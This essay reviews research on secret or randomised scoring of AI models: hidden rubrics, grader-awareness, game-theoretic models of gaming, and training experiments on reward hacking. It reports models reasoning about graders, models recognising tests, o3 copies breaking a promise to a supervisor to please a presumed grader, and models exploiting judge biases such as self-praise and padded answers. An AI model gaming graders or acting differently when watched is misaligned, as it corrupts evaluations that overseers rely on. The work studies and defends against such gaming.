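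Even under the ordinary rubric, predicting a grade is easier than knowing how to raise it. A model that expects to get a mathematics problem wrong can predict "bad" without knowing the other five criteria. The results are therefore better evidence that models can tell which questions they will fail than that they can reconstruct a hidden rubric.

### What models infer about their graders

A model can also form beliefs about its grader during training, even if the developer doesn't want it to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They found that metagaming increased in safety tests, capability tests and games during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, but they say it is not harmful in itself. *Models may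 behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical reply, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming.

Transcripts cannot show how much such reasoning affects behaviour, since a model may act on beliefs it never writes down, or write down beliefs that don't affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the effect directly on versions of o3 from before any safety training. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise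 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Because the researchers planted these beliefs, the experiment shows that a model may act on what it thinks the grader rewards, but not how often it would guess this correctly. There is some evidence that models try to guess. In tests designed to bring the behaviour out, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of o3 transcripts. In one transcript they selected, a grader's stated preference conflicted with a user's, and the model sided with the user because it guessed that graders would reward that. They also note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present and what it rewards.

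*Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of grading in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned it. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this awareness did not affect the model's behaviour, and a model can recognise a test without knowing its rubric.

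When an evaluator publishes its standard but hides its judge, it matters more whether a model can tell which judge it faces. Atla, a company that builds evaluator models, has designed a test for this. Researchers tell a model the true identity of its judge in one conversation, a false identity in another and nothing in a third. With N possible judges, a model that names the right one more than 1/N of the time has inferred something about the judge. If it also scores higher when told the true identity than when told a false one, it can exploit what it knows. Atla's post gives no results.

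### Hard to guess but still worth measuring

A good rubric is partly predictable because it reflects what people want from an answer. Most doctors could guess that a rubric for advice about sudden chest pain would include telling the patient to get emergency help. If a model also predicts this and gives the advice, its answer improves. An evaluator can easily make a rubric unpredictable by making it worse. For example, no developer would guess that a fifth of the marks were for mentioning a lighthouse. The reversed rubric in *RPRA* would also surprise most developers, but it rewards answers that nobody wants.

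Guessing the rubric does harm when it leads to gaming, for example when a model fills a report with every fact the rubric might list. An evaluator can make this harder by keeping the aim predictable and the details unpredictable. A program that claims to handle any problem size should handle 1,536 as well as 1,024, so either is a fair test. Similarly, a medical rubric could depend on an invented patient's unusual combination of conditions, so that a model has to work out what matters for that patient.

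Dietz, Zendel and colleagues recommend secrets that require real understanding of the context or subjective judgement. Assessors using subjective judgement may disagree, and their criteria may be hard to predict partly because they reflect personal taste. Secrets based on context are safer, though the Roundup example shows that a model with access to the same documents can still guess some of the questions. Before relying on secrecy, an evaluator could ask several current models to write the rubric, then add up the weights of the criteria they get right.

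If that share is high and the criteria are good, replacing them with stranger ones would make the evaluation worse. The evaluator can instead choose at random which criteria will count, on the assumption that developers know all the sensible ones.

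## When does drawing the scoring function at random change what developers do?

Suppose developers know every scoring function in the family and the odds of each. If the evaluator draws function fᵢ with probability pᵢ, the expected score of a model x is

F(x) = p₁f₁(x) + p₂f₂(x) + … + pₙfₙ(x).

F is a fixed scoring function, so a developer who cares only about the average score can optimise for it as for any published rule. When the candidate functions differ only in their weights, F is the score under the average weights. In the earlier example, choosing between the two sets of weights with a fair coin gives model A an expected score of 76.5 and model B one of 78.5. Publishing the weights 0.35 / 0.3 / 0.35 would give them exactly those scores every time.

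Drawing criteria or judges at random has the same problem. Grading on 5 criteria picked at random from 20 of equal weight gives, on average, the same score as grading on all 20. If one judge in five adds 10 points for self-praise, self-praise is worth 2 points on average, and a developer who can add it with no drawback still will. If all five judges share the bias, the draw doesn't reduce the value of self-praise. A developer can also train on F directly by picking a new rubric or judge at random at every step, which is close to a method called rubric dropout.

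Any further effect of drawing the scoring function at random depends on what a developer gains from a score, what resources gaming takes, and how much the developer knows about the family of functions it is drawn from.

### Cautious developers and pass marks

Suppose a developer has one unit of effort to divide between rubrics A and B. Its score under each rubric equals the effort it spends on that rubric, and a fair coin flip determines which rubric counts. The table shows the average payoff from two ways of dividing the effort.

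| What a score of s is worth to the developer | Half on each rubric | Everything on A |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √s, so each extra point is worth less | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| s², so each extra point is worth more | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 for a score of at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 for a score of at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In the top row only the average score matters, so the developer has no reason to prefer one division of effort to another if A and B are equally easy to improve. If one is even slightly easier, the developer does best by putting all the effort there. Suppose a unit of effort adds 1.1 points on A or 1 point on B. Putting it all into A earns 0.55 on average, an even split earns 0.525, and no other division beats 0.55. The developer therefore ignores B, even though it counts just as often as A.

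The square root describes a risk-averse developer, who prefers a certain 0.5 to a coin toss between 0 and 1. An even split guarantees a score of 0.5, worth √0.5 = 0.71, while putting everything into A gives a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal probability. If A is again 10% cheaper, this developer does best by putting 52% into A and 48% into B, so the random draw almost removes the incentive to specialise.

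A developer that wants first place may be closer to the row with s². Coming third with a balanced model might earn it nothing, so it gains by optimising for one rubric and hoping the coin flip selects it. Randomised scoring would make this developer's model narrower.

Depending on where it is set, a pass mark can encourage a developer to prepare for both rubrics or to specialise in one. With a mark of 0.5, the developer can prepare for both and always pass. With a mark of 0.6, it can't reach the mark on both and an even split always fails, so its best option is to prepare for only one and pass half the time. An evaluator that raises the mark to be strict may therefore get more specialised models. Specialising is safer if the developer can resubmit and the rubric is redrawn each time, because a model built for A alone then has a 7 in 8 chance of passing within three attempts.

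A developer able to prepare for both rubrics may still prepare for neither. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and preparing for a rubric takes effort worth 0.6. If the evaluator publishes a single rubric, preparing for it is worthwhile. If the evaluator picks between two by coin toss, preparing for each one raises the chance of passing by only one half, which is worth 0.5, so the developer prepares for neither. This is a good result if the preparation would have been gaming, but a bad one if it would have been safety work.

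The evaluator can also get breadth without a draw by publishing both rubrics and making the score the lower of the two marks. An even split then scores 0.5 and a bet on A scores 0, whatever the developer's attitude to risk. However, the evaluator has to grade every model on both rubrics, which may be expensive if the grading needs experts.

### A coin toss between two sets of weights

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when the extra breadth justifies the extra risk. Their model has an employer who pays a worker for two tasks. One task costs the worker λ times as much effort as the other, where λ is at least 1, and only the worker knows which task that is. The employer sees a noisy measure of each task and values balance. Its benefit is

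(δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort) / (δ + 1),

so the larger δ is, the more the neglected task matters. For AI, the employer becomes the evaluator and the worker a developer who knows which of two behaviours it can improve cheaply.

If the employer publishes equal weights, the worker does only the task he finds easier. An employer who knew which task that was could fix this by paying λ times as much for the other one. Offering two contracts, one for each kind of worker, doesn't help, because each worker takes the contract meant for the other kind, which pays more for the task he finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with linear pay can get both kinds of worker to work on both tasks.

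In the randomised scheme the employer commits in advance to a coin toss between two pay formulas. One pays β for each unit of measured performance on task 1 and kβ on task 2, and the other swaps the rates. The number k lies between −1 and 1, and a lower k makes the two formulas more different. A worker who neglects a task now faces a gamble over his pay, and he can insure himself by evening out his effort. As long as he works on both tasks, the gap between his two efforts is

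gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures his aversion to risk. Say that one task costs 20% more than the other, β is 1 and k is 0, so that each formula pays for one task only. A worker with r = 4 puts 0.23 units into the cheaper task and 0.19 into the dearer one. With r = 1 the split is 0.31 to 0.12, and with r at 0.4 or below he goes back to doing only the cheaper task.

Publishing the weights is sometimes better because the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk of a random draw. It is better when the worker has no private information to exploit, either because the employer knows which task the worker finds easier or because he finds them equally easy (and the measurement errors are not perfectly correlated). It is also better when the worker is not risk-averse enough for the draw to make him do both tasks, or when δ is no larger than λ, meaning that the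 employer's wish for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for one task. In each case, some published contract produces the same total effort with less risk and at least as much benefit to the employer.

Ederer and colleagues also find three settings in which the draw beats every published menu, provided the employer values balanced effort enough. In the first, the worker only slightly prefers one task, so a little risk is enough to even out his effort. In the second, he is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise. In the third, the errors in the two measures are tiny or almost perfectly correlated, so the employer loses little by relying heavily on one measure. In the extreme version of each setting, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task the worker preferred.

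Their formulas also apply to less extreme cases. In one such case, one task costs the worker 20% more than the other, δ is 3, and the errors are uncorrelated, with r times their variance fixed at 0.08. The best published menu is then worth 0.045 to the employer, while the best randomised scheme is worth 0.061 if r is 4 but only 0.037 if r is 1. An employer who knew the worker's type could get 0.086. Whether randomising is better therefore depends on r, which measures how cautious the worker is, and an AI evaluator would have to guess this about a company.

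A company whose sales depend on one flagship model passing one test has good reason to insure itself against a bad draw. A company that submits many models has less reason to, because its good and bad draws can cancel out. Unlike the employer, the evaluator does not pay developers to bear the risk, so they bear it unpaid if the test is compulsory and may stay away if it is voluntary.

More seriously, the result depends on linear pay, as Ederer and colleagues acknowledge. An employer free to publish any pay formula could always replace the coin toss with a sure payment that the worker values equally, at lower cost. In the example with the square-root payoff, let a and b be the developer's marks on rubrics A and B. An evaluator could publish the score (½√a + ½√b)². An even split would score 0.5, worth 0.71 to the developer, and a bet on A would score 0.25, worth 0.50. Both values are the same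 as under the draw. Ederer and colleagues defend linear pay by arguing that workers find complicated formulas hard to understand. That argument is weaker for a company full of engineers, and some nonlinear formulas, such as taking the lower of two marks, are simple.

The draw makes more sense when the evaluator can't measure everything. In an extension with many tasks, Ederer and colleagues let the employer reward a random subset, which saves on monitoring. Like lowering k, making the subset smaller makes effort more even but pay riskier. For example, an AI evaluator might have only enough expert reviewers to grade two behaviours out of ten. If it announced which two, developers could ignore the other eight.

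The evidence for the theory is thin. Ederer and colleagues point to the law-school rankings of *U.S. News*, which used a published linear formula. Schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures. This shows that people game published weights, but not that a random draw would have stopped them. A direct test may come from a laboratory experiment by Edoardo Gallo and Margaret Meyer, *Gaming and Stochastic Contracts*. Meyer (2026) lists it in her CV as a current project, not a working paper, so there are no sample or effect sizes yet.

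### Drawing the pass mark

A random draw can also discourage gaming by a developer who doesn't mind risk, if the verdict is pass or fail and gaming takes resources. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study candidates who can spend resources to raise a single feature without changing their true quality. The evaluator publishes a list of rules and promises to pick one at random after the candidates have acted. If each rule is a pass mark, this is equivalent to publishing the probability of passing at each level of the feature.

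In the simplest example, half the candidates are at level 1 and inadequate, and the other half are at level 2 and adequate. A candidate who moves from level 1 to level 2 gives up half the value of a pass and remains inadequate. If the evaluator sets the pass mark at 2, everyone at level 1 moves up and passes. If it sets the mark at 1, everyone passes without moving. Its only other option is to fail everyone. All three options get half the verdicts right.

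If a fair coin decides whether the pass mark is 1 or 2, a candidate at level 1 has a half chance of passing. Moving up to level 2 would make passing certain, but the effort would exactly cancel the gain. Braverman and Garg assume that candidates move only if they come out ahead, so nobody moves. All the adequate candidates pass, half the inadequate ones fail, and 75% of verdicts are right. The expected-score argument still holds, because the chance of passing is a fixed function of the level. But no single pass mark can produce a function that rises from a half to one.

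This accuracy figure treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Half the inadequate candidates still pass, so an evaluator worried about dangerous models would rather fail everyone or find a harder test. The gain in accuracy also depends on the scale ending at level 2. If there were a level 3, and climbing each level took effort equal to half the value of passing, candidates at level 1 would gain nothing by climbing to a published pass mark of 3, while those at level 2 would still gain. The random draw is therefore most useful for accuracy when the evaluator cannot raise the pass mark, as on a benchmark where the leading models already get nearly everything right.

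When there is room, the draw can still save effort. In another of their examples, levels run from 1 to 100, candidates are adequate from 50 upwards, and gaining each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of a pass. With a published pass mark of 52, every verdict is correct, because a candidate at 49 would need effort equal to the full value of a pass to reach it. But adequate candidates at 50 and 51 have to game their way up to 52, which takes effort equal to two thirds of the value of a pass for the first and one third for the second.

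Suppose the evaluator instead draws the pass mark from 49, 50 and 51 with equal odds. Each extra point in that range adds a third to the chance of passing but takes effort worth a third of a pass, so candidates gain nothing by gaming. The candidate at 49 now passes a third of the time, and the one at 50 fails as often. With one candidate at each level, the draw causes an average of two thirds of a wrong verdict. The published mark causes no wrong verdicts, but it makes adequate candidates waste effort worth a whole pass.

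Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that adequate candidates spend on gaming. They prove that, under mild conditions on the costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to game. To show this, they take any rule and calculate each candidate's chance of passing after its best move, minus the cost of that move. The evaluator then gives the candidate this lower chance without requiring the move. Adequate candidates are at least as well off and inadequate ones pass no more often, so efficiency cannot fall. The theorem holds only if wasted effort counts at least as much as accuracy. An evaluator who cares only about correct verdicts would choose the published mark of 52.

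The most accurate random rule can also look perverse. In a third example, there are three equally common levels, and candidates at levels 2 and 3 are adequate. Candidates at level 1 can copy level 2 without effort, but reaching level 3 from either level takes effort worth 0.9 of a pass. The evaluator passes everyone at level 3, nobody at level 2 and a tenth of those at level 1. Candidates at level 2 then climb to level 3, those at level 1 stay where they are for a one in ten chance of passing, and about 97% of verdicts are right. A rule that never favours a lower level over a higher one gets at most two thirds right. Still, few evaluators would want to defend publicly a rule that fails everyone at level 2 and passes some candidates at level 1.

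All these schemes need the evaluator to keep its promise. In the example with two levels, once no developer has gamed, the evaluator can see who is adequate and could get every verdict right by ignoring the coin and using a mark of 2. Developers who expect this will game after all. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the evaluator could do even better by breaking its promise after the candidates have responded to the rule.

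Ederer and colleagues get a milder result for the employer in their model. If the employer picks the odds at the same time as the worker chooses his effort, the outcome is the same as with a promise. If it picks the formula after seeing the results, the worker balances his effort even more, because he expects the higher rate to go on his weaker task. The two models differ because Braverman and Garg's evaluator wants correct verdicts and goes back to a mark worth gaming, while the employer wants to pay less and so penalises the worker for neglecting a task. An AI evaluator that chose the weights after seeing the scores might also make developers more careful, but it could choose weights that hurt a company it disliked.

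Braverman and Garg name further obstacles. The law may require identical applicants to receive identical outcomes. A single draw for the whole round meets that requirement within the round, and each developer still faces the same odds when it prepares as it would with separate draws. Having several evaluators is another obstacle, because the overall chance of passing depends on how many there are. If three evaluators each tossed their own coin to choose between marks 1 and 2, and a developer needed only one pass, an inadequate model would succeed 7 times in 8 without any gaming.

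They suggest noise as an alternative that doesn't require a promise from the evaluator. If the evaluator sees only a noisy version of the feature, the candidate can't be sure how a small boost will affect the verdict. In one of their examples, a fixed rule using noisy features is more accurate than any fixed rule using exact ones. An evaluator could add noise by collecting less data, for instance by grading only a small sample of transcripts. It then can't decide to use the exact feature after all, because it doesn't have the information. Noise also makes the verdict on an honest model less certain, so the right amount depends on how hard gaming is, which the evaluator may not know.

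### When developers don't know what is in the family

The discussion so far has assumed that developers know the candidate scoring functions and the probability of each. Truong, Wang and colleagues drop that assumption in *Strategic Evaluation* and also allow for an evaluator who doesn't know everything that matters. In their framework, a "task" is any function that assigns a number to an AI model. A task can be a single prompt or a rule for aggregating results over a dataset, so the theory covers drawing the scoring function at random as well as drawing questions. Society attaches a weight to each task, and the evaluator wants to maximise the weighted average score across all tasks but can run only the ones it has.

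Their first theorem shows that if some tasks are missing from the evaluator's set, no fixed, published test can guarantee that the developer's best response is the model that serves society best. For any such test, the proof takes a model that does badly on it, invents a missing task at which that model excels, and makes the task important enough to outweigh the rest. A published test can still lead to a good model, since skills that raise one score often raise others.

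Truong and colleagues analyse a remedy in which the evaluator draws one task at random from its set and uses the model's result on it as the score. The developer knows about the draw but not what the set contains. They show that the developer then chooses the model with the best average score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks that task is to be drawn. If the developer believes that a task outside the evaluator's set might come up, it has a reason to prepare for that task too.

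A small example shows the size of the effect. In it, four behaviours matter equally, the score on each is the square root of the share of training effort spent on it, and the evaluator can test only behaviours 1 and 2.

| What the developer expects | Share of effort on behaviours 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Average score over all four |
|---|---|---|
| A published test of 1 and 2 | 50% / 50% / 0 / 0 | 0.35 |
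| A secret draw, with odds of 40% / 40% / 10% / 10% | 47% / 47% / 3% / 3% | 0.43 |
| A secret draw, with equal odds for all four | 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0.50 |
| A secret draw, but only ever from 1 and 2 | 50% / 50% / 0 / 0 | 0.35 |

The evaluator does the same thing in the last three rows, and only the developer's beliefs differ. The gain comes from the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test. If the evaluator published its true family, which contains only behaviours 1 and 2, the developer would return to an even split between them.

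The random draw itself has no effect on behaviour in this model. Truong and colleagues assume a risk-neutral developer, so the expected-score argument applies with the developer's beliefs in place of the true odds. A fixed secret test would produce the same behaviour if developers held the same beliefs about it. Truong and colleagues describe their randomised mechanisms as "effectively private benchmarks". The result supports keeping the family of scoring functions secret, whereas the models of Ederer, Braverman and their co-authors apply to a family that everyone can see.

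Their main one-shot theorem limits how much society can lose:

loss ≤ 4B × distance between the developer's beliefs and society's weights.

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. The distance is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If the developer's beliefs match society's priorities exactly, the distance is 0 and the developer builds the best possible model.

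The theorem's bound on the loss is loose. In the second row of the table, each belief is off by 0.15, so the distance is ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.3. Scores run from 0 to 1, so B is 1 and the bound is 4 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.2, even though the loss can't exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.07. A slightly tighter version of the proof replaces 4B with 2B, which lowers the bound to 0.6. The theorem guarantees a small loss only when developers' beliefs are already close to society's priorities.

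Truong and colleagues argue this is plausible for well-informed developers who assume that the evaluator is well informed too. Large AI companies build their own private tests and often know more than evaluators about what can go wrong. But they may also know how many people the evaluator employs, which experts it has hired and what it tested last time. A developer who can tell that nobody at the evaluator speaks Swahili has little reason to prepare for a test in Swahili. Developers' beliefs also tend to narrow as they see more results, which Truong and colleagues address in a repeated version of the game.

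A simulation of the one-shot game used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. It had eight underlying skills, extracted from those answers, and a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used just four of the skills. Publishing more of those 90 tasks didn't help, because the developer still trained for the same four skills. Under the secret draw, the developer came close to the best possible model only if it knew of all eight skills and had sampled enough tasks to train on. A large sample from a few skills left most of the gap between the developer's model and the best possible one.

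The simulation assumes that developers expect the evaluator to test whatever they know about, so it can't show whether real developers would expect this. It also randomises only the questions, not the rubrics or judges. Both the simulation and the theory assume that every gain on a task is a real improvement. This assumption suits a random choice of behaviours to test better than a random choice of judges. If developers expect the evaluator to pick from several language-model judges that all favour long, confident answers, the same theorem predicts that they will train their models to write such answers.

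## What happens when rubrics and judges vary during training?

The experiments that come closest to testing randomised scoring directly vary the rubric or the judge while a training algorithm optimises a model against them. The algorithm is an imperfect stand-in for a developer because it has no beliefs about which rubric will come next and can't choose to play safe or gamble on first place. It is also scored on a new draw at every training step, whereas a developer might face one draw per round of testing. The experiments can show whether varying the score makes reward hacking harder to learn, but not how a company would react to being told that its score will depend on a random draw.

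### Training against a fixed rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured what goes wrong when the rubric stays the same. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge. Each question had its own weighted rubric, with nearly 30 criteria on average. Every 20 training steps, the model answered separate test questions, whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The proxy judge graded these answers, and so did a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much.

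At first, both judges' scores rose. For the 8B model in medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The science answers from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

Strictness alone can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose, because a stricter gold judge would have given lower marks throughout. A gold judge that made more mistakes as the model's style changed could explain it, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. The set-up is close to a small trial of secret scoring, since the gaming showed up in the gold judge's scores because the model had never trained against that judge.

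### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes one line of the training procedure. At each step, a random fraction f of the criteria does not count towards the reward. Let mᵢ be 1 if criterion i counts at this step and 0 if it does not. With weights wᵢ and verdicts sᵢ as before,

reward = (m₁w₁s₁ + m₂w₂s₂ + … + mₙwₙsₙ) / (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₙwₙ).

At least three criteria always count. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging. The tests always use the full rubric.

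The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All 16 need to be scored on the same draw of criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria and each draw picks three of them to count. Response X meets criteria 1 to 4, and response Y meets only 1 to 3. With separate draws, X might be scored on criteria 4, 5 and 6 and get 1/3, while Y is scored on 1, 2 and 3 and gets full marks. With a shared draw, Y can tie with X but never beat it. Yang and colleagues therefore make a new draw for each prompt at each training step and apply it to the whole group.

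On average the reward still favours the same responses as the full rubric, just as the expected-score argument predicts. What dropout adds is noise, and it adds more to some responses than to others. Take a response's lead over its group on each criterion, measured in rubric points. If each criterion drops out independently, then

average total lead = (1 − f) × total lead under the full rubric,

variance of total lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads on the separate criteria).

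Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single heavy criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. At f = 50%, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first response and 1 for the second. The algorithm gets a less reliable signal from the response that depends on one criterion, so it may be slower to learn a trick that satisfies only that criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism. The formulas also leave out GRPO's later step of dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

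Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. One of the medical rubrics, about a childhood injury called nursemaid's elbow, has three differently worded criteria that all require the response to say that the injury becomes less common after age five. If each drops out independently half the time, all three disappear together only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, a model that has learned to insert a stock sentence about age still gets credit for it. Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria in advance and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time.

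### What dropout changed

The table shows the average gold score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: about 30% | Medicine: about 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: about 30% | Science: about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

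Dropout raised the late gold score in every setting except one. The exception was the smallest model in medicine, which scored about 50% with or without it. The proxy judge's scores hardly changed, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed the improvement. For the 8B model, they averaged about 88% without dropout and 87% with it in science, and 68.5% either way in medicine.

Most of the reward hacking remained with dropout. In science, the 8B model trained with about 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The proxy judge gave credit where the gold judge did not on 29.5% of all criteria, down from 37.3% without dropout. The peak was similar with dropout (69.8%) and without it (67.5%), so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model, by the gold judge's scores, than training with dropout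 to step 600. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, the models trained with dropout kept their advantage.

The gains were largest on criteria that require thinking about the particular question. For the 8B model at about 50% dropout, the pass rate on awareness of the patient's context rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the rate on communication rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%.

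Most of these figures come from a single training run, so gains of two or three points could be chance. In the one setting with a repeat, the 4B model in medicine at about 50% dropout, Yang and colleagues got 26.2 (the figure in the table) and 23.1. The second score is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The gains of six and seven points for the 8B model in science are harder to dismiss as chance. Block Dropout's advantage over independent dropout is also uncertain. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in all six combinations of subject and model size, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored lower, at 25.1 against 26.2.

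On the 8B medical model, late gold scores were 28.7 with 20% dropout, 28.5 with 40% and 27.7 with 60%. The last is half a point worse than with no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria were left to cover what makes an answer good. An alternative called POW3R also did worse than no dropout, scoring 27.0. It keeps every criterion but gives more weight to those on which the model's responses differ most. Yang and colleagues suspect that these are often the criteria the model is just learning to game. They used a simplified version of POW3R, so this is not a full test of it.

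### One gold judge or a panel of three

A single gold judge may have quirks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one judge and checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This measure is cautious because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member approves it.

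When Qwen2.5-7B trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In the dropout experiment, by contrast, the models kept getting worse after their peak. The two studies used different models and measures, so their effects are not directly comparable.

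The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of all the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. Choosing between these two judges at random would therefore change the error rate more than the kinds of error.

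Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

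Wang and colleagues did without a gold judge by planting a known bias in the training judge. A second judge added a bonus whenever a response contained an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for itself, and they measured quality by the score without the bonus. Reward hacking appeared in six of eight combinations of bias and task. On an instruction-following task, it began around step 116 for particular words, step 301 for a particular format and step 478 for self-praise.

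Models found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Rubric Dropout may do little against such a bias, because it adds the least noise to responses that do well on many criteria. The planted bonus also applies to the whole response, so it remains no matter which criteria are dropped. An evaluator would have to vary the judge to weaken that kind of bias.

### Averaging and weighting judges

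Averaging two judges' scores gives the same expected reward as choosing one of the judges by a fair coin flip at every step, but with less noise. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested averaging but not random choice. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately against each of five judges, using the same medical rubrics. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge.

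Training against the plain average of two judges' marks did no better than training against the better judge alone, because the average diluted that judge's marks with the worse one's. Training against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 0.296, against DeepSeek-V3.1 0.338, and against the average of the two 0.307.

Two changes to the ensemble raised the score:

- **Weighting by confidence.** A judge that marks from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each mark. Liu and colleagues took the expected mark and weighted each judge by 1 / (1 + variance). If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 1 and 5, the weights are 1 and 0.2, and the combined mark is 3.83 instead of 3.5.
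- **Dropping disagreements.** If the two judges' marks differed by more than a set threshold (1.2 points in medicine), the response got its group's average reward, so the model learned nothing from it.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini as judges, confidence weighting by itself scored 0.330, worse than either judge alone. Adding the second change raised the score to 0.364, the best result in the study. On science questions, the full method scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

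The medical gain depends heavily on the threshold. In a trial on 1,000 HealthBench questions with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, dropping disagreements of more than 1.2 points gave a score of 0.330. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.4 gave 0.301 and 0.273, both lower than the 0.314 with nothing dropped. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using questions from the same benchmark as the final result, which probably inflates the medical gain. GPT-4o mini both trained the models and graded the test, but the winning ensemble still came first when a judge from another company regraded the answers.

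Disagreement between the judges is useful information here, and drawing one judge at random discards it because nobody sees what the other would have said. Filtering out cases where the judges disagree uses that information, but it also removes from training any case where one judge spots dangerous advice and the other misses it. An evaluator who ran both judges on the final model could instead send such cases to a person.

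### Rubrics that change with the model

Several projects in 2026 tried rewriting the rubric as the model changed. *CARE* (2026) gives two reasons for doing so: a rubric may contain loopholes, or it may fail to cover a new kind of hacking that appeared only during training. Drawing criteria at random from a fixed set can weaken a loophole, but it can't cover a kind of hacking that the set misses, because it adds no new criteria.

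DynamicRubric, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), takes several responses from the current model, and a second model writes weighted yes-or-no questions that tell them apart. A third model answers the questions for each response, and the weighted total is that response's reward. The second model gets a higher reward for questions that divide the responses. If a share v of the responses pass a question, the reward for writing it is v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half pass and 0 when all do.

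Reversing every verdict would leave this measure unchanged, so on its own it rewards a question that favours worse responses as much as one that favours better ones. The researchers therefore also reward the question writer for agreeing with existing rankings of answers. In practice, the rankings made less difference than the theory might suggest. In tests of how well the rubrics predicted preferences, average accuracy was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the rankings and 52.7% without the reward for dividing responses.

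An 8B model trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 58.5% when it was trained on fixed rubrics written by a model nearly 30 times as large. In a second round of training, an updated question writer gave better results on all four benchmarks than the first-round one. Tencent now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for all the AI answers in WeChat Search, after live tests in which people searched more and spent longer there. These results show that fresh rubrics can produce better-liked answers, but they don't measure reward hacking, and people may also spend longer on answers that are merely more appealing.

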